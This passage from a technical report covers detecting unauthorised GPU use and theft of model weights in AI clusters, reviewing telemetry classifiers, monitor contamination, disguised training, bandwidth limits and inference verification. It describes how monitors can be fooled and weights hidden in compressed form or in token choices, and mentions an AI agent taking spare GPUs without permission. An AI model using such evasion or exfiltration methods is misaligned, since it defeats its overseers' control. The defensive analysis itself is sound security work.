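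NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, part of a design for running proprietary models, lists what the host should check before a confidential machine starts, including secure boot, memory encryption and the GPU's firmware. Checking the GPU matters because the weights are there most of the time, and a check of the CPU alone would not cover it.

Attestation also fills the gap in Liu and colleagues' assumption, since it can show that a host started with an uncompromised kernel. It can do the same for the DPU, but it can't show whether someone has broken into either one since. The vulnerable model servers on Sysdig's and Wiz's honeypots could all have passed attestation, because each was the genuine program and the bug was part of it.

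NVIDIA offers a partial remedy in App Shield Agent, a sample program for BlueField cards. It fingerprints the parts of a process's memory that the process shouldn't be able to change, then rechecks them at intervals. This can reveal altered machine code long after start-up. It wouldn't cover most Python training code, which the interpreter keeps in ordinary writable memory. Confidential computing would block it too, because it needs to read the host's memory.

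On the example's training hosts, which the developer owns, a DPU monitor would probably be most useful alongside the host sensor. A long-running process that appears in the DPU's list but not in the sensor's records is strong evidence that someone has tampered with one of the two. On rented, confidential inference hosts, the developer could require attestation before releasing the weights, then rely on a sensor inside the virtual machine and network records from outside it. A skilled intruder who took control of the virtual machine's kernel could still deceive the sensor inside it.

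## Can GPU telemetry show what a cluster is really computing?

A host sensor can identify the program that opened a GPU, and a DPU can check that the program is still running, but neither records what the GPU calculates. GPU telemetry offers indirect evidence, because the GPU's power draw over time varies with the calculation.

Most research on identifying workloads from GPU telemetry comes from people who want to verify international agreements on AI, with an inspector checking whether a data centre's operator is secretly training a model. A developer guarding its own cluster is instead looking for an intruder, a dishonest employee, or an AI agent using spare GPUs without permission. Both rely on the same measurements and face most of the same difficulties.

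### What a GPU reports

NVIDIA's GPUs report their condition through NVML, a software library that comes with the driver. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs have long provided:

| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Power | Electricity the GPU board draws, in watts |
| Temperature | Heat of the chip |
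| Clock speeds (two readings) | How fast the calculating units and the memory run |
| Memory used | How much GPU memory programs have reserved |
| GPU utilisation | Share of recent time in which any program was running on the GPU |
| Memory utilisation | Share of recent time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory |
| Traffic in and out (two readings) | Data moving between the GPU and the host |

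None of these metrics contains prompts, weights or training data, so a cloud provider could collect them without reading its customers' work. Utilisation is easy to misread because it shows 100% whenever a program runs all the time, even if the program uses only a small part of the chip.

Collecting the readings takes little processor time or storage. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, collected similar readings every second from 756 GPUs in a university cluster for 31 days. Their collector used less than 0.05% of a host's processor time and wrote 20 to 100 megabytes per host per day. At that rate, the 1,000 training hosts in the running example would produce at most 100 gigabytes a day.

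The power reading is imprecise. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested it on more than 70 GPUs in *Part-time Power Measurements*. On the A100 and H100, two common data-centre models, the sensor samples only 25% of the running time, so large changes in power during the other 75% can go unrecorded. They also found an error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a GPU that draws 700 watts.

### Why training, inference and mining differ in rhythm

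In each training step, the GPUs calculate, exchange results and calculate again, nearly in sync. Their power falls while they wait for the exchange. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), calculation typically takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly during the exchange, so a job that draws 35 megawatts while calculating might fall to 7. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) assumes a much smaller drop, about 30%, in its simulation of a data centre. The size of the drop probably depends on how much of the exchange a job can do while still calculating.

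Inference has no such regular rhythm. Reading a prompt takes heavy calculation, while producing the answer token by token depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read its memory. Requests join and leave the batch at every step, which blurs any cycle. Between requests, the model stays loaded and the GPU does almost nothing. In the cluster Lei and colleagues studied, GPUs serving models to users spent 61% of their running time in this state, compared with 12% to 13% for training and for inference on stored batches of data.

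Cryptocurrency mining repeats one kind of calculation without waiting for users or other GPUs, so a miner earns the most by keeping the load high and steady. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes an earlier detector that relied on GPU power, temperature, fan speed and utilisation, and reportedly caught 99.86% of GPU miners.

One reading a second is too slow to follow a one-second training cycle, which takes at least two readings per cycle to measure. When Kimpson and colleagues slowed their simulated meter from two readings a second to one, detection of training fell from nearly 100% to 33%. A meter that averaged over a full second did equally badly, because the high and low parts of the cycle cancelled out. A detector that uses ordinary GPU counters has to rely on slower patterns, such as how memory use grows as a job starts.

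The rhythm can also disappear for legitimate reasons. Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the electricity grid, so operators try to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that makes GPUs do extra work during the pauses, drawing up to 800 watts. On a region-scale training cluster, it removed the training pulses completely. EasyRider instead smooths power in the rack's power supply, so the swings no longer reach the grid but the GPU's own sensor still measures them. Anyone who sets up a detector needs to know which kind of smoothing the site uses, and where it happens relative to the sensor the detector reads.

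### "Is this training?" and "Is this the declared work?"

A security team can use these patterns to ask what kind of work a GPU is doing, or whether it is doing the work someone declared. The scheduler's record of jobs can serve as the declaration. The choice of question decides what the monitor catches:

| Event | "Is this training?" | "Is this the declared work?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training on an inference host | Alarm | Alarm |
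| A miner on an inference host | No alarm | Alarm |
| A researcher's private training job under a team's name | Training, but so is everything else there | Alarm only if it runs differently from the declared job |
| A legitimate new model that nobody has recorded yet | No alarm | False alarm |

These are the results each monitor should give if it works perfectly. Checking for training makes most sense on the inference cluster, where there shouldn't be any. Checking whether work matches what was declared covers more attacks, but someone has to keep the declarations up to date, which would be tedious on a training cluster whose researchers change their code every day.

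### Recognising training from ordinary counters

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier for the first column of that table. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with at most eight GPUs in one machine. The runs covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 that had nothing to do with machine learning, such as physics simulations, video rendering and mining. (A table in the same paper counts 16 of the last kind.)

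The classifier takes the nine readings once a second, usually for 30 seconds, and calculates 166 features from them. Some features are averages, and others describe how a reading changes over time, such as how closely power now resembles power ten seconds ago. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether the work is machine learning and, if so, whether it is training.

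The features that describe change over time matter because a snapshot isn't enough to identify training. The researchers also ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how much computation each did per byte read from memory. In 35% of them, the ratio fell within the range for training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. The 98.2% figure covers nearly all the runs, including those disguised in ways the classifier had already seen. On undisguised work, accuracy stayed above 99% even when the researchers tested the classifier on a GPU model left out of its training data.

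The classifier detected considerably less disguised training when the disguise was new to it. A version that had learned only from ordinary workloads detected anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the disguise. With examples of other kinds of disguise added, it detected an average of 92% of the training hidden by a kind it hadn't seen. Its lowest rates were 43%, against a group of disguises designed by someone who had studied the classifier's internals, and 59%. With examples of every kind, it detected all of the disguised training.

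Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, partly because training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, which makes its energy use impossible to hide. This argument is only partly convincing, because a power meter doesn't measure energy per token, and a busy model server can use as much energy as a training job by answering more requests.

A better argument for telemetry is that disguising a training run slows it down. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that four disguises cut training speed on one H200 by 28% to 69% on average. That loss might deter a developer that pays for its own GPUs, but an intruder using stolen GPU time may accept the slowdown.

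Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the GPU's power cable and sampled it ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training stood out mainly for a short quiet period, absent from inference, when the GPU updates the weights at the end of each step. Their most effective disguise reduced detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule that looked for the quiet period raised it to at least 98%.

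The probe's readings are also harder to fake. An intruder with full privileges on a host could make the software report false GPU readings or replay old ones, but can't change the current through a cable without changing the work. Few operators would fit a fast probe to 8,000 GPUs. A power meter for each host is a cheaper but crude check. If eight GPUs draw 700 watts each and every reading is 5% too low, the total is off by 280 watts, enough to conceal a fairly busy extra job.

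### Checking against the declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared both approaches on the same recordings. Kimpson used a similar current probe to record 23.4 hours of current from one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating tokens and sitting idle.

His declared-work monitor never sees an example of training. It is an isolation forest, a method that keeps splitting the recordings at random. An unusual recording ends up alone after a few splits and gets a high score. To decide how high is too high, Kimpson scored a separate set of declared recordings and put the threshold τ at the level that 95% of them stayed below:

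τ = the 95th percentile of scores on declared work

The monitor evaluates current in five-second windows, each starting one second after the previous one. It raises an alarm when three of the last five windows exceed τ and ends the alarm after five ordinary windows in a row.

On the test day, Kimpson ran 188 scorable episodes of hidden training, lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The declared-work monitor caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, although 47 began while an alarm from earlier activity was still on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of purely declared work. The trained classifier also caught all 188. In about half an hour of token generation, the classifier raised three false alarms and the monitor raised none, but that period is too short to rank the two.

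The declared-work monitor and the classifier differed most on work that was neither declared nor training, such as plain matrix multiplication. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, while the classifier never raised an alarm. Kimpson didn't test a cryptocurrency miner, but one would probably produce the same result.

A declared-work monitor depends on its recordings, and gaps in them can make it fail in two ways. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which made it useless, but the problem was obvious. When he included idle time only in the recordings used to set the alarm threshold τ, the monitor scored this unfamiliar data so high that the threshold rose too far and it missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working.

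Contaminated recordings also weaken the monitor without any visible sign. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold made the monitor miss one of the hidden runs. A security team could easily do this by accident if it records its baseline while an intruder is already active. Similarly, a detector that relearns from the past hour comes to accept a long-running miner as normal.

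The remedy is to occasionally run a known unauthorised workload and check that it sets off the alarm. The healthy monitor flagged 100% of known training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%. The test workload must resemble the hidden work, because in the contaminated case the monitor still flagged ordinary training but missed the hidden run.

Kimpson's five disguises barely reduced detection, which stayed at 99.9% or higher. However, none adapted to the monitor, and he left out the kind that had caused problems in the earlier studies. His declared work was also very simple, since one model on one GPU has few ordinary states, but a monitor using a baseline from a single session still flagged 29% of token generation on other days.

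### A "miner" that looked like an idle model server

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, propose a security chip attached to the AI chip in devices such as cameras and vehicles. They didn't build the chip, but to show that its method could work, they recorded ordinary NVML readings from L40S GPUs under six conditions, for about 300 seconds each.

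The "miner" was a stand-in that, instead of mining, ran the same matrix multiplication as the "training" program with different scheduling. It drew 87 watts, compared with 349 for the training program and 45 for an idle GPU, and its reported utilisation was 0% while its clocks ran near their maximum. Benda and colleagues say that no legitimate work produces these readings.

Lei and colleagues' measurements contradict them. On the same GPU model, an ordinary job that was loaded but waiting drew about 110 watts with almost no activity, and the clocks often stayed high. Power hadn't come down after 34 minutes of waiting. Benda and colleagues' inference program had the same profile as the miner, with 0% utilisation, high clocks and a power draw of less than 90 watts. The two differed in traffic to the host, which was 15 times higher for inference, but a model server with no requests would also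 have little traffic.

Lei and colleagues counted 4.6 million periods of at least five seconds in which a loaded GPU was nearly inactive, or about 148,000 a day on 756 GPUs. A rule that flagged high clocks at zero utilisation could fire on most of them. Waiting longer before raising an alarm wouldn't be enough, because 1% of the periods, or about 1,500 a day, lasted at least 14 minutes.

In the simulated theft of model weights, the program was supposed to copy 1 gigabyte from the GPU to the host repeatedly, but the GPU's counter showed only 603 kilobytes a second. At that speed, one copy would take 28 minutes, far longer than the recording. Either the counter missed most of the traffic or the program hardly copied anything.

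The study shows that six programs on a quiet GPU can produce six distinguishable sets of readings. It gives no false alarm rate, and couldn't have measured one with a single short recording per condition. Its most useful finding for a cluster may be an accidental one from earlier runs on shared GPUs, where an "idle" GPU showed 99% utilisation because someone else's job was running on it.

GPU power could still help in cases like the second ShadowRay campaign, where the dashboard's readings fitted both a hidden miner and an idle model server. A miner under heavy load should draw several times as much power as an idle server.

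### Thirteen thousand false alarms a day

A detector that is right 98% of the time would be unusable on a large cluster if every mistake became an alert. Judging each of the example's 8,000 training GPUs every five seconds takes 17,280 decisions per GPU per day, or about 138 million in all, and a 2% error rate would make about 2.8 million of them wrong.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|
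| 1 in 100 | 1,380,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,800 |
| 1 in 1 million | 138 |
| 1 in 138 million | 1 |

Reviewing 13,800 alarms a day at five minutes each would take 1,150 hours, or 144 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The 3.06% rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured would produce more than 4 million alarms a day. Kimpson's monitor did far better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single GPU, but the same rate on 8,000 GPUs would mean about 22,000 false alarms a day.

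A larger share of alarms are false when attacks are rare. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, roughly half of the windows were training, so 97% of alarms were correct. If hidden training occupied one window in 10,000 on an inference cluster, only about one in 310 alarms from the same classifier would be correct.

No one has shown that a detector raises false alarms on as few as 1 in 10,000 harmless windows. To be 95% confident of such a rate, a tester needs about 30,000 independent harmless windows without a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's results imply that they had about 12,000 harmless windows, which overlapped and so were not independent.

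### Pooling evidence over a whole job

An operator can cut the number of alarms by waiting for several suspicious windows before raising one. If each window had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely flagged, at least three windows in a group of five would be falsely flagged about once in 100 billion groups. The cluster would then raise one false alarm every two years.

Successive windows are not independent. A harmless program that looks odd at noon will probably still look odd five seconds later, because the same program is still running on the same data and the same chip. If false alarms come in ten-minute bursts, the 13,800 false alarms form about 115 bursts a day, and every burst passes the three-out-of-five test. Overlapping windows are even less independent. Kimpson's five-second windows moved forward by one second, so each shared 80% of its data with the one before.

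False alarms are also correlated across GPUs. If a new software library changes how a job runs, all 8,000 GPUs may look unusual at once. Analysts should receive a single alert for the job. For the same reason, matching readings from 8,000 GPUs don't count as 8,000 independent pieces of evidence.

Kimpson and colleagues worked out a careful way to pool evidence over time. Their simulated meter measures the power of a whole facility, and the detector gives each five-minute window a score. The method then goes as follows:

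1. Compare the score with those of 5,000 windows known to be harmless. The p-value is roughly the share of harmless windows that scored at least as high.
2. Convert it into a weight, e = 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 gets 0.71.
3. Multiply the weights together as the run goes on.
4. Raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

For harmless work, the weights average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. The chance that it passes 1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the monitor runs. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would push it past 1,000, since each has a weight of 5 and 5⁵ is 3,125. In 2,000 simulated days of harmless work, the test raised three false alarms.

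That guarantee assumes that harmless windows are independent, which was true in the simulation but might not be in a real data center. A harmless job with an unusual rhythm could keep producing high weights until the product passed the limit. The 5,000 reference windows therefore have to come from the cluster itself and include its unusual jobs.

Correlation also helps some attackers. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows on average, but some runs were easy to detect in almost every window and others in hardly any. If the detectable windows had been spread evenly across runs, a day's 288 windows would have exposed every run. The pooled test flagged 44% of the disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, and waiting longer wouldn't have exposed most of the rest.

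With one pooled decision per GPU per day and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the 8,000 GPUs would produce about eight false alarms a day, which a small team can investigate. One decision per job, at 100 jobs a day, would produce one false alarm every ten days. But pooling over a whole job could hide a miner that runs on a single host, because its readings would be a thousandth of the total. Pooling also takes time, so someone who needs a GPU for only ten minutes may be gone before enough readings have accumulated.

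### What has been tested on large mixed clusters

Nobody has published a test of these detectors on a large cluster running many kinds of work. Kimpson's results come from one GPU, and Rahman and Tajdari never used more than one machine at a time. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated a whole data centre. They based the training part on published measurements but devised the inference part themselves, without checking it against real recordings.

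The difference in rhythm also appears at scale. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises measurements from cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare, because the GPUs peaked together, while inference left about 21%. Rahman and Tajdari found disguised training easier to detect on several GPUs, where they caught at least 99.6% of it, than on one. They attribute this to the extra traces GPUs leave when they exchange data. That should apply even more to training across many hosts, but hosts exchange data over a different network, which Rahman and Tajdari didn't test.

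The false alarm rates are much less likely to carry over. Rahman and Tajdari say they left out data processing and model servers with many simultaneous users, both common in a mixed cluster. Kimpson and colleagues warn that inference on large stored batches and server pools that only process prompts can both have a training-like cycle. In Lei and colleagues' cluster, 15% of long jobs spent more than half their running time loaded but inactive, so even jobs of the same declared type may look different. Each GPU in that cluster was assigned to one job at a time. When customers share a GPU, its readings mix their work, and none of the studies tried to separate it.

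Without training a classifier, a developer can check whether GPUs are running programs when the scheduler has assigned them no job. Lei and colleagues matched each second of GPU readings with the scheduler's records, which is the data this check needs. An L40S with no assigned job should draw about 35 watts, and a draw of 110 watts means that a program is loaded. The check should produce few false alarms once the operator has listed maintenance tasks and crashed jobs that never released their memory. It would detect a miner on an unassigned GPU, but not one inside an approved job. To detect the second kind, the developer could compare each GPU in a training run with the thousands of others that should be doing the same work. This method is promising, but none of these studies has tried it.

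## Can the theft of model weights be detected as they leave?

The weights in the running example take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to send them out depends on the connection speed.

| Outgoing speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |
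| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years |

Responders have three months to find a transfer of the weights at 1 megabit per second, but at 1 gigabit per second, a transfer that starts at midnight finishes before the morning shift arrives.

An unexpected terabyte of outbound data should be easy to notice on the training cluster but could go unnoticed in the inference cluster's ordinary traffic. Suppose the 100 inference hosts together produce a million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes of text per token. Ordinary answers would then total 4 megabytes a second, or a terabyte every 2.9 days. Because about ten terabytes would leave every month in normal use, defenders couldn't tell from volume alone whether the weights were included.

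### Who reads the weights, and where data may go

Logging file reads gives the earliest warning, because a thief normally has to open a file before sending it. Each log entry must include the account, program, host, file and number of bytes. When the inference cluster loads a new release, each of the 100 hosts reads the full terabyte, producing 100 terabytes of legitimate reads in a short time. Alerts on reads at other times should be rare enough to investigate each one. On the training cluster, the operator can check each read against the scheduler's records.

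The record has to cover backups too. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that someone who copies an encrypted backup from another system then needs only the key. A typical key is 32 bytes, too small to trigger a volume alarm. They recommend logging every restore from a backup and blocking copies to personal storage.

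Records of file reads don't help against an intruder who has taken over the model server, because the server already holds the weights in memory and the intruder doesn't need to open the file again.

The next defence is a list of approved destinations, which a firewall outside the host can enforce. A training host may need to reach only internal storage, the scheduler and a local copy of approved software packages. If the firewall blocks everything else, an intruder can't upload a checkpoint directly to a rented storage account. The firewall doesn't have to read the data, so encryption doesn't weaken this defence.

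Model servers on the inference cluster should be able to reach only the gateway, which replies to whoever sent the request. Rinberg and colleagues suggest letting a message out only if it matches an incoming request, so that a compromised server can't start a transfer by itself. But anyone can open an account and send requests, so even after the operator has closed the other routes, a thief could still receive the weights in the model's answers.

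### Alarms on volume

A volume alarm on the training cluster can be strict. If the hosts normally send almost nothing outside, the operator can investigate even 1 gigabyte a day of outbound traffic. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take nearly three years.

On the inference cluster, an alarm set 20% above normal traffic would let through an extra 0.8 megabytes a second, enough for a terabyte in 14.5 days. A real threshold would have to be looser because demand varies through the day, and a thief can send more when the cluster is quiet. Comparing the bytes sent with the number of tokens produced works better. If a million tokens normally take 4 megabytes and the gateway counts 5, something else is leaving. The gateway should do its own counting, since an intruder on the model server could falsify the server's figures.

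The operator also needs separate thresholds on outbound data for each host, account and destination. Rinberg and colleagues describe a theft in which 10,000 servers simultaneously leak one ten-thousandth of the weights each. Such a theft could finish before anyone responds, even if the alarm goes off immediately. Volume alarms also can't catch a thief who hides weight data in the model's answers without making them longer.

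### A limit that software can't lift

An intruder with full privileges on a host can silence an alarm or raise a limit set in software, but can't make a slow physical link faster. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases its protection of weights on this kind of physical limit. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND defined in 2024, and describes a system that could plausibly withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk from ten months earlier, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between the second and third levels.

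The draft standard describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", still more isolated areas for every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training and inference. The main rules are:

- Each enclave stays within one building or site, and no network directly connects two enclaves.
- Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave. Anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that someone carries.
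- Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs inside. Nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Operations on the weights need the approval of two authorised people.

Thiergart and colleagues call for monitoring, including traffic analysis and continuous tracking of bandwidth use, but the hardware limit is meant to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected".

The draft's section on communications requires links between sites to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, each certified to at least Level 3 of the US government standard FIPS 140-3. The draft gives no number for the bandwidth limit, which organisations must set according to the size of the model and the threat they face, and it lists the threshold among its open questions. It also requires tests of whether data can get out, but lets organisations decide how often to run them.

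The section on system integrity extends code signing to the GPUs, including the small programs that carry out single operations. An intruder on the host might still leak data by running several approved operations in a certain order. Under the draft, operators should prevent this, for example by having the chip's firmware accept only approved sequences. Whether that is feasible for ordinary training and inference is also an open question.

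In the example, the missing bandwidth limit would have to be about 254 kilobits a second for the theft of 1 terabyte to take a year. That leaves room for about 8,000 tokens a second, which might be enough for a model used only by its developer's own researchers, the intended use in the draft. The public service in the example produces 125 times as many tokens. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and that other controls are necessary where that isn't the case. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or by summarising results inside the enclave.

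Security monitoring also uses this bandwidth. GPU readings from the 1,000 training hosts could amount to 100 gigabytes a day, or about 9 megabits a second. A link that could carry all those readings across the boundary could also carry the weights out in ten days. The analysis system therefore has to sit inside the enclave or receive only summaries.

A looser limit is still useful on a public service. If the operator in the example capped the inference cluster's output at 64 megabits a second, twice its average, a thief who took over the whole link would need a day and a half to send out the weights, instead of two hours over an uncapped gigabit link. According to Rinberg and colleagues, Anthropic already limits outgoing bandwidth to protect its weights.

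### A smaller copy leaves sooner

This arithmetic assumes the thief sends the weights at full size. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress them first. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it afterwards with more training.

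The experiment used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, which store each weight in 16 bits. Both were compressed, then trained further to repair the damage. The smaller model was retrained on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of what its developer originally used, and the larger one on 50 million. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

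| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The repair training alone couldn't have produced these scores, because models with random weights still scored close to guessing after the same training. An existing compression method reduced the smaller model's scores to the level of guessing at 1.15 bits.

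Brown and colleagues' results don't support their claim of 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs". Their best result was a 14-fold compression of the smaller model, which lowered its exam score by 1.6 points and made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression, about half of its lead over random weights, though its repair training was also much shorter. They based their highest figure, 160-fold for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, only on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and didn't run the compressed model to see whether it still worked.

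Compression would nevertheless make the theft in the example much faster. The model already uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it sevenfold, to 144 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, the weights would leave in 13 days instead of 93. The bandwidth limit meant to make the theft take a year would make it take only 52 days, and the operator would have to cut the limit to about 1,100 tokens a second to restore the full year. Nobody has tested whether a trillion-parameter model still works after this much compression, but an operator who sets a limit should allow for the possibility.

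Defenders can also use compression. Brown and colleagues mention a proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to compress the answers before they leave, which would allow a tighter limit. If compression made the text four times smaller, the example's normal traffic would fit into 8 megabits a second.

### How much the kind of output matters

Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft would take if the thief could receive data only through normal answers to customer accounts:

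T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days, M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that could carry stolen data. The example is a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, with N = 200,000 and s = 0.1.

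| What each account receives a day | Full-size weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |

One image a day increases the traffic 51-fold, which speeds up the theft more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model's servers from those that generate images, audio or video, and limiting the traffic between them. A thief on the language model's server could then use only the text traffic, which is much smaller.

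Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of discovery each day. For the text-only service, this gives the thief a 0.25% chance of sending out the full-size weights undetected, and an 83% chance if the weights are compressed. These figures are only illustrative, because the daily chance is a guess. It also stays the same however much data the thief sends, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness.

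They argue that detection could be better because an inference server has one narrow task, receiving requests and returning answers in a consistent format. Simple inspection of its traffic should therefore reveal anything unusual. They add that resource use varies greatly between requests, which could hide an intruder. Compressing the weights would take computing time and storage on the server, giving the defender another chance to notice the theft, though an intruder could spread the work out.

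If detection fails, a watermark may show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues slightly altered one layer of a model to record a time and a location, which took a tenth of a second on one GPU. They could still read the watermark after brief further training, but they didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

### Recomputing the answers

An intruder who controls a model server might send data out in its answers. Inference verification looks for this by checking whether the model would have produced those answers.

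A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the server's software then picks one using pseudorandom numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, another computer can therefore repeat the choice. In Rinberg and colleagues' design, it works like this:

1. The server that passes messages between users and the model logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact version of the model.
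2. A separate verification server picks answers at random, in a way the intruder can't predict.
3. It runs each prompt and its answer through a trusted copy of the model. Because the answer already exists, the model can process all of its tokens in a single pass, typically with 3 to 10 times the throughput of writing them.
4. For every token, it estimates how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to choose it, and flags the token if the likelihood is below a threshold.
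5. The security team reviews answers with significant discrepancies.

The verification server can't require an exact match, because even an uncompromised server will sometimes send a token that the verification server wouldn't have chosen. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on how many other requests share the batch. When two tokens are almost tied, this rounding can change which one is chosen.

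This tolerance lets the intruder hide a little data in the choice of tokens, and the design's main achievement is to limit how much. If n tokens would pass the check at some position, the choice there can convey at most log₂ n bits, which is zero bits for one token, one for two and two for four. The sum over all positions is the most that could leak without a flag, whatever technique the intruder uses.

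The verification server can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry stolen data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The sample size needed doesn't depend on the amount of traffic, but it rises as the share of answers carrying data falls. If that share is one in 10,000, a 99% chance of including at least one takes a sample of about 46,000.

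### What the 200-fold slowdown assumes

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry stolen data without being flagged, so they claim that theft would take at least 200 times as long. With 1,000 gigabytes of outgoing traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

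In the running example, the 0.5% limit would lengthen the theft from 2.9 days to 19 months, or to about 12 weeks for the compressed copy. This assumes that, without the limit, the thief could use every outgoing bit, which would mean replacing all the answers with raw data, and customers would notice that at once. If the thief could use only a tenth of the traffic, as Brown and colleagues assume, the limit would slow the theft by a factor of very roughly 20.

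The claim also depends on several conditions:

- The verification server is honest and runs the right code.
- The log is complete, and the intruder can't alter it.
- The intruder can neither predict nor influence which answers the server checks.
- Every outgoing message belongs to an incoming request.
- No data leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

An intruder skilled enough to take over the model servers might well reach the log or the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues reply that the verification server is easier to isolate because it doesn't need to be fast or have much contact with the rest of the system. The argument for putting a monitor on a network card is similar, but this one is probably stronger because the verification server has only one job and needs to send out little more than a verdict.

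The paper's threat model allows an outside attacker to choose the seed, which conflicts with an appendix that says the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can influence the random numbers. Operators should follow the appendix and not let customers set seeds.

The paper also gives two false alarm rates for its main result. The abstract gives fewer than 1 in 100 tokens, while the list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. If errors were independent, a 500-token answer from an honest server would contain at least one false flag 99% of the time at a rate of 1 in 100, and 5% of the time at 1 in 10,000.

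Numerical noise may be worse in a real service than in the test. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini, the answers diverged at about 5% of the points they reached. The rate was 0.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own equipment. With more noise, the operator must either accept more tokens or tolerate more false flags. Many services also have a smaller model draft the tokens to speed up generation. Rinberg and colleagues discuss this technique but didn't test it.

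### Checking after every answer, indefinitely

Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how many flagged tokens, over what period, should bring in a responder. A simple rule will eventually raise a false alarm, because a test with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each check has a 63% chance of raising at least one in 100 independent checks.

In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, described a test that limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%, however long it runs. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is also an author of the 2025 paper.) It keeps a running score for the evidence, which starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

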